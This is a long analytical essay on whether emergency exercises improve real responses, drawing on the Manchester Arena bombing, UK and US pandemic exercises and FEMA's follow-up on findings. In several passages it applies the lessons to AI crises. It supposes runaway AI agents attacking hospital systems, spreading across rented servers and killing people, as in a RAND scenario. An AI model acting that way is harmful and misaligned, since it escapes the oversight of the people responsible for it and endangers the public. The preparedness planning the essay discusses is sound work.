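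Of the 18 such measures in the full list, only the first in this table differed significantly. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 18 independent comparisons would produce at least one "significant" result by chance about 60% of the time, but a p value of 0.001 is low enough to make chance an unlikely explanation here. People who had exercised probably did feel better prepared by their training, but they didn't rate what they or their organisations actually did significantly higher.

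This might mean that the exercises had little effect on the response. It could also mean that they benefited everybody, which a comparison of individuals can't detect. One interviewee said that consultants who had missed the exercises were glad to work beside people who knew what to do. Likewise, if ambulance controllers send the right patients to the right hospital, every doctor there benefits, including those who have never heard of Socrates.

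Nearly half of the people in the comparison group who answered the question had also rehearsed their organisation's major incident plan in the previous three years, compared with 89% of the exercise group. Skryabina and colleagues also suggest that a four-point scale may have been too coarse to detect differences, but some of the averages exceed four, so at least some questions must have used a longer scale.

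The operations-based exercise, Socrates, may have been more useful than the tabletop, Elsa, but the evidence is uncertain. Of the 28 respondents who had been to Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had been to Elsa. The gap was much smaller among the eight people who had attended both and were in the best position to compare them. Five of them credited Socrates and three credited Elsa, but eight is far too few people to be sure of that difference.

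Elsa was also at a disadvantage in the survey because it was mainly for commanders, while 70% of respondents had hands-on roles in the response. A tabletop about distributing casualties may help the person who runs the system without changing anything a nurse notices. Other evidence better supports the idea that realistic practice finds more faults. In *Determining surgical surge capacity with a hybrid simulation exercise*, a trauma centre used 103 people made up to look injured and discovered several problems that its earlier tabletops had missed.

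### Is this "strong objective evidence"?

Skryabina and colleagues relied almost entirely on what volunteers said about themselves, between eleven weeks and nearly seven months after the bombing. Their conclusion that the study provides "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response is therefore too strong. Health organisations passed on a link to the survey, and staff chose whether to answer. People who thought the exercises had helped them had more reason to reply and to agree to an interview. Of the 21 people interviewed, 13 had been to at least one of the two exercises.

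Several interviewees said that changes prompted by the exercises had saved lives. They may be right, but the study didn't compare patients' survival, waiting times or treatment with those in a similar attack elsewhere. Three of the five researchers also worked for Public Health England's emergency response department when the exercises took place, though not on the teams that ran them. The researchers acknowledge that the study relies on self-reports and may suffer from selection bias, but their conclusion doesn't reflect these limitations.

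The interviews are still useful because some of their claims are specific enough to check. Hospital records might confirm one person's decision to keep theatre space free for head injuries, whereas a researcher can't check a statement like "the exercise helped". The decision to follow the new plan is an even better example, because it affected the whole response and a public inquiry later judged the result without relying on the survey.

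### What went wrong at the scene

The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by Sir John Saunders, agreed that the draft hospital plan had worked well. Casualties went to the hospitals best equipped for their injuries, and staff were ready for them. But Saunders was concerned about how long casualties had waited to reach hospital, and found that a great deal had gone wrong before they left the Arena.

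The response started well. Armed police quickly established that there were no armed terrorists in the City Room, the foyer where the bomb had exploded, and guarded its entrances. Paramedics could then have gone in to treat the injured and help move them out on stretchers, but only one was in the room for the first 44 minutes, and only three ever went in. Police officers, Arena staff and members of the public carried people out on advertising hoardings, crowd barriers and tables.

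Firefighters had suitable stretchers and the training to help, but took more than two hours to arrive. Their service, GMFRS, called its response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective" in its *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*. Saunders heard from firefighters who were angry and ashamed that they hadn't been able to join the rescue. He concluded that one of the dead, John Atkinson, would probably have survived with a better emergency response, and that there was a remote possibility of saving Saffie-Rose Roussos. The evidence showed that nobody could have saved the other 20.

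The three services had agreed principles for working together that required their commanders to meet in one place or at least talk to one another, but the commanders did neither. Much of the initial work fell to the police force duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton. After false reports of gunfire, he declared Operation Plato, the plan for responding to an attack by roaming gunmen, but he didn't tell the fire and ambulance services, which couldn't reach him because so many people were trying to phone him.

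Sexton told the inquiry that he had kept quiet deliberately, because he feared the other services would hold back people needed in the City Room. Saunders rejected this and ruled that Sexton "simply had too much to do", according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022). If Saunders is right, an exercise should test whether one person can do the job. If Sexton's account is right, the three services need to practise deciding together how much risk to accept.

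The survey of health staff was very unlikely to reveal these failures, because only five of its 86 respondents worked for an ambulance service and it didn't cover police officers or firefighters. Hospital staff could truthfully report an excellent response even though injured people had been left waiting on the floor of the railway station next to the Arena.

### Winchester Accord

Much of this had already gone wrong in a police exercise in May 2016. The exercise, Winchester Accord, staged a mock terrorist attack at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre. Fire and ambulance crews expected a police commander to call them to an agreed meeting point, where they would discuss the risks. BBC News' *Manchester Arena attack* reports a fire officer's evidence that nobody called until the police exercise coordinator told the firearms commander to do so. The crews went in an hour and a half late.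 ITV News' *Arena Inquiry* (2021) adds that a police inspector had refused to let them in.

During Winchester Accord, the teams who sort casualties waited more than two hours to be sent in, according to a second BBC News report. In its debrief, the ambulance service wrote that such a delay in a real emergency would "unequivocally" have led to deaths. The force duty officer also had more to do than one person could manage. Saunders called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan a proper response.

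Exercise Sherman, in July 2016, simulated an attack in the City Room itself. The Independent reports that the lawyer for the inquiry said all the issues raised by the exercises came up again, to some degree, on the night of the bombing. Later in 2016, the police inspectorate warned a senior officer that the force relied too heavily on the duty officer (Ng, 2021, *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*).

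The three services held joint briefings in January and February 2017, at least seven months after Winchester Accord. In March they took part in Hawk River, a tabletop about an armed terrorist. During the exercise, an officer who did the duty officer's job said there wouldn't be time to open a shared call with the other services and give a running commentary. The tabletop therefore exposed one of the main problems two months before the attack, at a fraction of the cost of a mock attack on a shopping centre.

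The exercises had found serious faults, but the services didn't correct them in time. Greater Manchester Police admitted in 2022 that it hadn't acted on lessons that could have eased the burden on the duty officer. Some of the remedies were simple. According to GMFRS, the emergency services introduced a shared radio channel, tested three times a day, in the same month as the bombing, and a dedicated phone line to the duty officer in June.

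Better practice wouldn't have solved every problem, because only seven of the ambulance service's 319 available vehicles could deploy immediately, according to HSJ's *Inquiry into Manchester Arena bombing calls for review of capacity*.

The inquiry is better evidence than the survey about what happened, since it could compare witnesses' accounts with CCTV and expert opinion. But it was looking for failures and wasn't an evaluation of exercises, so it doesn't show whether the services would have done even worse if they had never exercised together.

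### Do hospitals that exercise more do better?

Researchers can also compare organisations that exercise often with those that don't. In *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013) scored how hospitals in one US state performed in the same tabletop exercise, which was about a hazardous materials incident. Hospitals that had done at least three exercises in the previous three years scored significantly higher than the rest.

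The researchers in this study measured performance, which is a clear advantage over the Manchester survey, which asked people how well they had done. They also checked other explanations and found that a hospital's size, whether it taught medical students, and how much training and experience its participants had made no significant difference to its score.

But the hospitals chose how often to run exercises. A hospital with an energetic emergency planner and a supportive chief executive will probably run more of them, and it will also keep its plan up to date, store the right equipment and send its best people to the statewide event. It might score well even if the earlier exercises taught nobody anything. Comparing hospitals of the same size doesn't remove this problem, because two hospitals with 300 beds can have very different planners.

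The test was also another exercise. People who have done several tabletops learn to say their decisions aloud, ask who is in charge and expect bad news halfway through. Evaluators reward these habits, but only some of them help in a real chemical leak. So the result shows that hospitals with more practice do better in exercises, but not that they do better in real emergencies.

How often an organisation exercises can be a misleading measure of how prepared it is. The inquiry heard that Greater Manchester Police had played a prominent part in training exercises, and anyone counting them in early 2017 would probably have thought the force well prepared.

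### Which conditions made the difference?

Four things seem to have helped the hospitals: they had exercised recently, they had a specific plan, the real event resembled the one they had practised, and they had fixed problems before it happened. The services at the scene had also practised recently and for a similar event, but that wasn't enough. Hawk River took place in the same month as Elsa and Socrates, and Sherman's imaginary attack was in the room where the bomb went off.

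The hospitals and the police differed much more in their plans and in how they fixed their faults. The hospitals had one new plan and had tried out the numbers in it, while the police had three versions of the Operation Plato plan, and officers in vital roles disagreed about which to follow. The hospitals fixed some of their faults in eight weeks, but the police duty officer was still overloaded a year after Winchester Accord. One night isn't enough to prove that these differences are why the hospitals did better, especially as their problem was easier in one respect. A surgeon treats a shrapnel wound in much the same way whoever caused it, whereas the commanders at the scene had to decide whether gunmen were still nearby.

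An AI crisis could include both kinds of work. If an attack disables a hospital's computers, nurses switch to paper whether the attacker was a criminal or a runaway AI agent. They can practise this with ordinary cyberattack scenarios, and the practice would probably carry over well. The officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced a problem more like the one facing the commanders at the Arena, because the right response depended on who was attacking, and they didn't know. Manchester's experience is a reason to expect that officials in that position would struggle even if they had rehearsed.

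Responders are more likely to have practised something like malicious use than something like loss of control. Security teams deal with human intruders every day, so an exercise on malicious use adds to skills they already have. Nobody has comparable experience of containing an AI agent that is working against them.

An exercise that closely resembles a real emergency could even mislead people. Socrates, Winchester Accord and Hawk River all featured gunmen, but there were none at the Arena. Practice with such scenarios may have made the false reports of gunfire easier to believe. But nobody has tested this, and Saunders thought Sexton was right to declare Operation Plato on the information he had. An official who has rehearsed only rogue agents might be too quick to blame one for an ordinary cyberattack. Organisers can guard against this by changing the culprit between exercises.

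How recently responders have exercised when a crisis comes is partly luck. The Manchester bombing came 54 days after Socrates. Several interviewees said the exercise was still fresh in their minds, and one doubted she would have done as well six months later. If a crisis is equally likely on any day, an organisation that exercises once a year has about a one in six chance of having done so in the previous two months. For a hospital that holds a major live exercise every three years, the chance is about one in eighteen. An AI company could drill its on-call engineers every month, but cabinet ministers are unlikely to have time for that. They would benefit more from something like the instruction cards that responders in Manchester used. One responder panicked for a couple of minutes, found her card, and then set up the control room as she had practised.

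Governments and AI companies could also copy the hospitals' plan. Its main strength was settling in advance a question that would otherwise have taken dozens of phone calls. An equivalent for a runaway agent might list which cloud companies would suspend which services, in what order, and who has authority to ask them. An exercise could then test whether the companies can do this in the time allowed. Players in AI exercises often have no such plan to practise.

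Some faults in an AI plan, such as a missing number or an engineer with no deputy, would be as quick to fix as the police phone line. Others, such as contracts that let every hospital veto a shutdown, would take much longer. Organisers could look first for anyone who, like the duty officer, would have too many tasks at once. In the first hour of an AI incident, one engineer might have to investigate the logs, revoke the agent's passwords, brief the chief executive and answer the government. In a tabletop she can describe these tasks one after another. To test whether she could do them all at once, the organisers would have to give her the real logs and have everybody ring her real phone. The inspector who devised part of Winchester Accord told the inquiry that the duty officer's role had never been fully tested in that way.

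## Did pandemic exercises prepare governments for COVID-19?

The UK government had more than three years to act on the lessons of Cygnus, a major pandemic exercise in 2016, before COVID-19. In June 2020, several months into the pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024. By comparison, the hospitals had less than eight weeks between their second exercise and the Manchester bombing.

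Exercises held before 2020 identified many of the problems that later hurt people, but governments often failed to act on the findings. Governments had also rehearsed coping with a pandemic much more than stopping one, so the exercises hardly covered some of the measures needed in 2020.

### Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was an operations-based exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic close to the worst UK planners expected. It lasted three days and involved more than 950 people from central government, the devolved administrations, the health service, eight local resilience forums (groups of local emergency planners) and six prisons. Most worked from their usual offices and phoned or emailed one another in real time. Ministers and officials attended four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. In the scenario, the pandemic could affect up to half the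 population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths, and the vaccine was on order but hadn't arrived.

Public Health England, which ran the Cygnus exercise, concluded in its official report, *Annex B* (2020), that the UK's command structures were sound but its plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed. Some participants had no written plan and relied on colleagues who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

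One of the most specific warnings was about social care. The health service planned to free hospital beds by moving patients into care facilities, but local responders doubted that the care system could support them all. In spring 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many without a COVID-19 test. The warning was about capacity rather than patients bringing in the virus, so acting on it might not have prevented every infection. But planners who had worked through such a transfer in detail would have been more likely to notice that risk.

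The government responded to Cygnus at first. In February 2017 a committee of the National Security Council agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for different kinds of pandemic, and to look at more radical ways to control transmission. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board began work the next month, but its work plan left out all three. The committee never met again, and the board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

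Officials had nevertheless matched the 22 lessons to existing or planned programmes, in a document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from July 2018, told the Inquiry that he found the board's existence reassuring. A minister who read that every lesson had a programme could easily have been falsely reassured in the same way.

Cygnus did lead to some useful preparation. Officials finished some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths. They also drafted an emergency bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Without Cygnus, ministers would probably have needed longer to write that law. The count of 14 incomplete lessons gives a draft bill the same weight as a care system that can absorb thousands of patients.

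### Alice

Exercise Alice, in February 2016, was much smaller but involved a disease more like COVID-19. Health officials in London worked through a simulated outbreak of MERS, a deadly illness caused by a coronavirus. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases, and about 650 other people might have caught the disease from them.

The participants wanted to know how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed whether isolation should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether hotels could house people. The exercise ended with 12 actions, including:

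- a test for the virus, with a plan to increase testing capacity
- a briefing paper on South Korea's outbreak
- a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation

The Department of Health didn't assign the actions to anyone. Its most senior official told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the department had partly pursued some of them. The department never completed the briefing paper or the quarantine planning.

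The unwritten briefing paper is the most revealing omission, because one official could probably have written it in a few weeks. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had better understood Asian countries' responses.

Councils couldn't make up for this, because nobody had told them about the exercise. The Local Government Association, which represents them, learned of Alice only in autumn 2022, through the Inquiry. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

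### The gap between two exercises

Together, Alice and Cygnus covered a small outbreak that responders might contain and a huge one that they no longer could.

| | Exercise Alice | Exercise Cygnus |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | MERS, a coronavirus | Pandemic influenza |
| Where the scenario began | Three patients in hospital | Week seven of the response |
| Scale | 50 confirmed cases, about 650 contacts | Up to half the population |
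| Main problem for players | Isolating patients and their contacts | Treating the sick and keeping services running |
| What COVID-19 also required | Doing this for many thousands of people | Slowing the spread from the start |

Neither exercise covered mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdown, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that no other UK exercise had covered them. Public Health England used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases, and its former chief executive said that it had never planned to carry out mass testing. When COVID-19 arrived, the government had to build a testing and tracing system almost from scratch.

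Exercise Cygnus began in week seven of a fictional pandemic, after the attempt to stop the disease had already failed. Players therefore couldn't discover that early testing would have helped, or that the country lacked the laboratories for it. They could do everything well and still leave believing that a government can only manage a pandemic's effects.

That belief predated Cygnus, though. Three weeks before the exercise, the Department of Health's board heard that quarantining thousands of people would raise "significant issues". The department had already paused its study of quarantine in East Asia, and the national strategy, written in 2011, was about influenza. So the planners based Cygnus on that strategy, and the exercise gave them little reason to question it.

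This also left the potential harm of lockdown largely unexamined. The government's risk assessments left out the side effects of such measures, an omission the UK Covid-19 Inquiry treats as a serious weakness. A government board noted in 2022 that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020. An exercise that included closing schools and businesses would have required the education and finance ministries to say what they would do next.

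Influenza was a reasonable thing to worry about in 2016, and no government can rehearse every disease. But officials could have found the gap without predicting COVID-19, by comparing the two exercises and asking what they would do if a disease like the one in Alice spread as widely as the one in Cygnus. The Inquiry found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had asked how the UK might slow or stop a new disease of that kind.

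The focus on influenza also can't explain everything that went wrong. Hospitals need staff, beds and protective equipment in any severe respiratory pandemic, and patients leaving hospital need somewhere to go. Cygnus was a suitable rehearsal for those problems. The UK had exercised for a coronavirus in 2003, after SARS. That exercise showed the need for contact tracing, quarantine, border health checks, protective equipment and a strategy for care homes. In 2016, planners identified some of the same needs again.

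Preparation for one emergency can also help in another. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that preparing to leave the European Union without a deal had made the UK "match fit" for COVID-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could redeploy, and had learned more about medicine supplies. Dowden had an interest in defending the work that displaced pandemic planning, but trained staff and knowledge of supply chains are useful in almost any crisis.

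AI exercises could leave a similar gap. RAND's Robot Insurgency begins after AI agents have killed people and spread around the world, so it resembles Cygnus, which was set in week seven of a pandemic. An exercise in which a company shuts down one agent on a test cluster is closer to Alice. Exercises also need to cover the period in between, when an agent has reached perhaps a few hundred rented servers and several companies might still contain it by acting quickly together.

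### Crimson Contagion and Clade X

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a large influenza exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, and many local health departments and hospitals. In the scenario, tourists returning from China brought home a new strain that made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000.

The department's draft report, from October 2019, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge and found that the country couldn't produce enough protective equipment and other medical supplies. Both problems had appeared by the time The New York Times published the draft in March 2020. The White House made FEMA the lead agency that month, weeks into the outbreak, and states were bidding against each other for masks.

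This case is less damning than Cygnus because officials had only about three months between the draft report and the first confirmed American case. That was enough time to settle which agency would lead, but not to build a domestic mask industry. A fair judgement of the exercise would therefore give more weight to the failure to settle on a lead agency than to the lack of domestic mask production.

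In May 2018, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held Clade X, a tabletop exercise in Washington in which a fictional group released an engineered virus. After 20 months, the virus had killed 150 million people worldwide. The ten players, most of them former senior officials, acted as the president's advisers. One recommendation from the exercise was that the US develop the ability to produce vaccines against a new pathogen within months instead of years.

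That happened in 2020, when regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But Clade X deserves little credit, because researchers had been developing the technology for years and the organisers were repeating advice that many specialists already gave. Judging exercises by whether their recommendations were carried out can therefore be misleading, since some would have been carried out anyway.

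### Event 201 and the conspiracy theories

The Johns Hopkins center held another exercise, Event 201, in New York on 18 October 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health responded to a fictional outbreak of a new coronavirus, which spread from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. About ten weeks after the exercise, China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan.

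The organisers recommended that governments and companies prepare to counter false information before the next pandemic, and that travel and trade continue during a severe one. The advice on travel and trade looks weaker in hindsight, at least for the first weeks. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, early restrictions on international travel helped Taiwan limit the spread of COVID-19. Players concerned about the world economy had good reasons to want open borders, but exercises can lead to recommendations made with confidence that a real emergency calls into question.

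By January 2020, people on social media were claiming that the organisers had predicted 65 million deaths from the new virus, or had planned the outbreak. The Johns Hopkins center said in a statement that month that the exercise wasn't a prediction and that its model didn't describe the real virus. The claims spread anyway, and a widely shared conspiracy film, *Plandemic: Indoctornation*, used Event 201 that August.

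The resemblance is unsurprising, because coronaviruses had already caused SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, and any specialist designing a scenario would have considered one. Some organisation holds a pandemic exercise in most years, so a real pandemic will probably begin within months of one. If the virus had appeared in the summer of 2018, people could have made the same accusations about Clade X.

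Nobody knows how much harm the theories did. Some believers would have distrusted vaccines even without Event 201, so counting believers would overstate its effect. But the organisers had to spend time correcting the record in the first weeks of the pandemic, when they had more urgent things to explain.

Keeping exercises private can cause problems. The UK government kept the Cygnus report from the public until October 2020, and the Local Government Association obtained a copy only after another organisation took legal action. The secrecy kept nurses' representatives and care home companies from learning of warnings that directly concerned them. It also let people suspect that the government was hiding something worse.

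### South Korea's drill

The most encouraging case is a small exercise in South Korea. On 17 December 2019, about two dozen specialists at the country's disease control agency worked through a scenario in which a family caught an unexplained pneumonia on a trip to China. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the specialists had used the drill to develop a method for identifying an unknown coronavirus, and that the agency used this method when the first suspected patient appeared in January. One of the drill's leaders said it was luck that the scenario matched the real outbreak so closely.

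In this case, the link between the exercise and the response is direct and specific. The specialists worked out a method that their own agency needed about five weeks later, and they didn't have to persuade another ministry to pay for anything.

But South Korea could not have built a laboratory network in the five weeks after its December drill. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry attributes the country's quick response to changes it made after MERS, including spare hospital capacity and a network of public and private laboratories that could rapidly expand testing. Taiwan had made similar changes after SARS. The drill probably saved South Korea some time at the start, but a country without those laboratories would have gained much less from the same afternoon exercise.

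### Did places that exercised more do better?

It is hard to isolate the effect of exercises by comparing countries. South Korea's MERS outbreak gave it a reason to hold exercises, but it also gave officials experience, led politicians to spend money and probably made people more willing to accept quarantine. All of these could reduce deaths from COVID-19. If a researcher found that countries with more exercises had fewer deaths, the difference might be due to other effects of a recent outbreak rather than the exercises.

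The bias can also make exercises look less effective than they are. Countries that expect to be badly hit, perhaps because they have crowded cities and busy airports, have more reason to hold exercises. Even if the exercises help, these countries might still have more deaths than a remote country that never held one.

Whether the Global Health Security Index predicted countries' COVID-19 outcomes depends on how their deaths are compared. In October 2019, the index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second out of 195 countries for epidemic readiness. Both then had high death tolls, and many people concluded that the index was worthless. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for countries' age structures and for unrecorded deaths, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. Neither result is much evidence about exercises, which are only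 one of the index's 34 indicators.

Comparing areas within one country would remove some of these differences. Only eight of the UK's 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus, so researchers could compare them with the other 34. But six of the eight had already exercised their flu plans since 2014, so they may have been unusually keen and had good planners, like the hospitals that did well in the American tabletop study. Local forums also couldn't order a lockdown or create a national testing system, so researchers could judge what they learned from Cygnus more fairly by how quickly each area got protective equipment to its care homes than by how many residents died.

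### Pegasus

In autumn 2025 the UK ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic simulation so far. Its three main days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of an outbreak. *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a statement to Parliament from the Department of Health and Social Care, describes the disease as a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

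The design of Pegasus corrected several of Cygnus's faults. Players began with the first cases, so they could practise containment. A minister told the House of Lords in January that every government department took part and about 6,000 professionals worked on each phase (Hansard, 2026). In material on the exercise, Scottish Government officials describe how responders in Shetland dealt with the effects on a remote community. Cygnus had relied on unsupported assumptions about how people would react, whereas the organisers of Pegasus used 16 focus groups and four surveys, involving 2,000 members of the public.

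Some old problems remained. Before Pegasus, 17 local resilience forums took part in a preparatory tabletop called Exercise Solaris. Their feedback included complaints about inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*. In the Lords debate, Lord Scriven passed on feedback that the forums now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained for Pegasus.

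Baroness Finn was also concerned that three days held weeks apart couldn't reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. This is a real limitation, because people make more mistakes when they are tired. But the gaps let organisers cover both the beginning and the later stages of a pandemic, instead of skipping straight to week seven. A separate exercise lasting several days and nights could test fatigue in one control room without involving 6,000 people.

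DHSC's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, published on 25 March 2026, uses early findings from Pegasus. It commits the UK's governments to preparing for diseases that spread by any of five main routes: respiratory, oral, through blood or sex, by touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. It also draws on Pegasus in promising access to a wider group of scientific advisers. These are sensible responses to the narrow planning before 2020. But the UK government describes the document as a strategy for rebuilding readiness, not a plan for responding to a pandemic, and gives itself until 2030 to improve its capabilities.

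The new strategy replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. In its July 2017 report on Exercise Cygnus, Public Health England had suggested reviewing the 2011 strategy, but it was not replaced until almost nine years later, after the COVID-19 pandemic.

Publication has been slow too. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. The government replied in its *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) that reports on its largest exercises might take up to 12 months. It plans to cover all four phases of Pegasus in one report, including a recovery phase scheduled for summer 2026. The report is due in winter 2026, according to its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) page. Neither the report nor any public account of the recovery phase had appeared by early December, 13 months after the last of the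 three main exercise days.

Waiting for the recovery phase may produce a more complete report, but the first three phases were ready for evaluation a year ago. The government could have published its findings from those phases separately. Local planners and care providers would then have had time to act on them, and outsiders could have checked whether the strategy dealt with the main faults.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) described the UK as underprepared and the government as apparently complacent. The committee considered every kind of emergency, from power cuts to war, so its verdict doesn't show that Pegasus failed. But it did criticise plans that deal with one emergency at a time, and Pegasus, like Cygnus, involved a single disease. When the Pegasus report comes out, readers can compare its findings with the 22 lessons from Cygnus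 to see how many the government has had to relearn.

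## What turns an exercise's findings into change?

An exercise can expose a fault in an afternoon, but fixing it may take months and be unpopular. In the invented hospital incident, the evaluator noted that the contracts let each hospital veto a shutdown. For anything to change, the after-action report has to list this as a finding, and someone has to be made responsible for fixing it, with a deadline and a budget. The contracts then have to be rewritten and tested in a second exercise.

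### From the evaluator's notes to a retest

Much of HSEEP, the formal US procedure for exercises, concerns what happens after the report. In *HSEEP Volume III*, an older guide to evaluating exercises, drafting the report is step four, and planning improvements takes up steps five to eight.

A finding can be lost before the report is final if the evaluator writes only "communication was slow" and leaves out the contracts. Participants can also ask for changes to the draft at a meeting after the exercise, and the hospitals' lawyers might prefer the vaguer wording. The report may also come too late to help. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that FEMA wasn't finishing reports on national exercises within the required six months. FEMA later said it had sent out the draft for its 2010 exercise within 60 days. Even a 60-day wait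 would have been too long in Manchester, where the bomb exploded 54 days after the second hospital exercise.

The improvement plan should then name an organisation, a contact person and a completion date for each fix. Auditors from FEMA's parent department checked what became of the fixes from Top Officials 4, a 2007 exercise about a radioactive "dirty bomb". They reported in *FEMA's Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2010) that some agencies in the national exercises never named a contact person, and that agencies often didn't replace one who left. Whoever is responsible for a fix also needs enough authority to carry it out. The AI company's lawyer, for example, can draft a new contract but can't make the hospitals sign it.

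Deadlines and budgets are easy to leave out of a plan. GAO's *Emergency Preparedness* (2014) describes a federal plan with more than 300 recommended actions to prepare for an improvised nuclear bomb. A later revision still lacked specific time frames, milestones and estimates of the resources needed to close each gap. In the hospital case, the hospitals might want a lower price for giving up their veto. If nobody can fund that discount, the lawyer's draft won't be adopted.

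Once the contracts have changed, the people on duty have to be told, or they will still ask for permission they no longer need in the next emergency. The last step is to test the changes in another exercise. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012) criticised FEMA for failing to share its lessons widely or confirm that its fixes worked. It recommended checking completed fixes in later exercises or real events.

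After Top Officials 4, FEMA included only 10 of the 54 fixes in the next national exercise, in 2009. That exercise was about preventing an attack, so most fixes to the response didn't fit. FEMA officials reasonably didn't want to test the same capabilities every year, and they pointed out that other agencies had run exercises on radioactive attacks. A retest can be much smaller than the original exercise. One phone call on a Saturday night would test whether the company can now reach someone with the power to stop the agent.

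People often neglect these later steps because the exercise is more visible. FEMA managers told the auditors that they had emphasized running exercises more than making the fixes. They were already planning the 2010 and 2011 exercises while preparing the one for 2009. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* (Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar complaints from 23 Iranian health managers, including missing corrective action plans, a lack of money, managers who left without passing on what they knew, and leaders who treated drills as a performance. The interviews don't show how common each problem is, but they suggest that FEMA's difficulties aren't unique to the United States.

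A simple remedy is to make one person responsible for following up with everyone who has a fix to make. The *Corrective Action Program* of Tennessee's emergency agency, TEMA, gives this job to the exercise manager, who tracks each fix until it is complete. But tracking fixes doesn't give someone the power to make others act. FEMA ran a central database of fixes from national exercises but couldn't require other departments to update it.

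### How many fixes get finished?

The published completion rates for US national exercises range from under 40% to 97%.

| Source | Fixes counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DHS inspector general, 2012 | From national exercises, with criticism of FEMA's record after those of 2007 and 2009 | Fewer than 40% completed |
| GAO, 2014 | Five departments' fixes from the 2010 exercise, about a nuclear attack | 98 of 104 closed (94%) |
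| GAO, 2014 | Five departments' fixes from the 2011 exercise, about an earthquake | 73 of 75 closed (97%) |

The lowest figure comes from Representative Bennie Thompson's statement *FEMA National Level Exercises Lessons Not Realized* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2012), which summarises the inspector general's audit. That figure is close to the rate for Cygnus, which was 36% by June 2020.

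The high figures are less impressive than they look because GAO counted a fix as closed if the department had carried it out, if events had made it irrelevant, or if the department had declined to do it. The database entries often weren't detailed enough to show which of these had happened. GAO also didn't verify the progress that departments reported. Some of the gap may still be real improvement, since FEMA had agreed in 2012 to tighten its procedures.

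The wording of a fix can also affect whether anything changes. Of the ten fixes that FEMA carried over from Top Officials 4, five began with "consider", "evaluate" or "investigate". A department can truthfully report such a fix as finished without changing anything, for example if it considers web conferencing and decides against it.

Counting closed items also doesn't measure how useful the work was or how important the open items are. After the 2010 exercise, the Department of Defense only had to convene a roundtable about who commands National Guard troops in such a crisis. It held working sessions for two years and then issued a formal instruction, which is much more useful than a roundtable, but the database would record one closed item either way. One of the few items left open was to find ways to connect the country's fire departments, which had no common method of communicating. A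 department that closed 50 easy items and left that one open would have a completion rate of 98%.

More recent figures are hard to find. GAO reported in 2020 that FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of the disasters from 2017 through 2019 and had no formal way to track fixes. Those were real disasters, not exercises. The Department of Homeland Security has since set up a system to prioritise such reports and set deadlines, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress. But the government doesn't publish the results of its national exercises, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* points out, so outsiders can't check whether the new system works. FEMA could release the number of fixes and their status without revealing anyone's weaknesses.

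### Fixing the procedure or questioning the assumption

Even a completed fix may deal with the wrong problem. The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people correct an error but keep the assumptions behind their actions. In double-loop learning, they also question those assumptions. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns the heating on when a room drops below 20 degrees. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether 20 degrees is the right temperature.

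Suppose officials find that they took three hours to reach the developer in the first turn of the FlowGPT exercise. They add a night-time phone number to their plan and cut the delay to ten minutes, which is useful single-loop learning. In the second turn, the criminals switch to the open-weight rival, and the officials realise their plan assumes that some company can always cut off the attackers. Rewriting the plan to protect hospitals and power stations regardless of who supplies the model would be double-loop learning.

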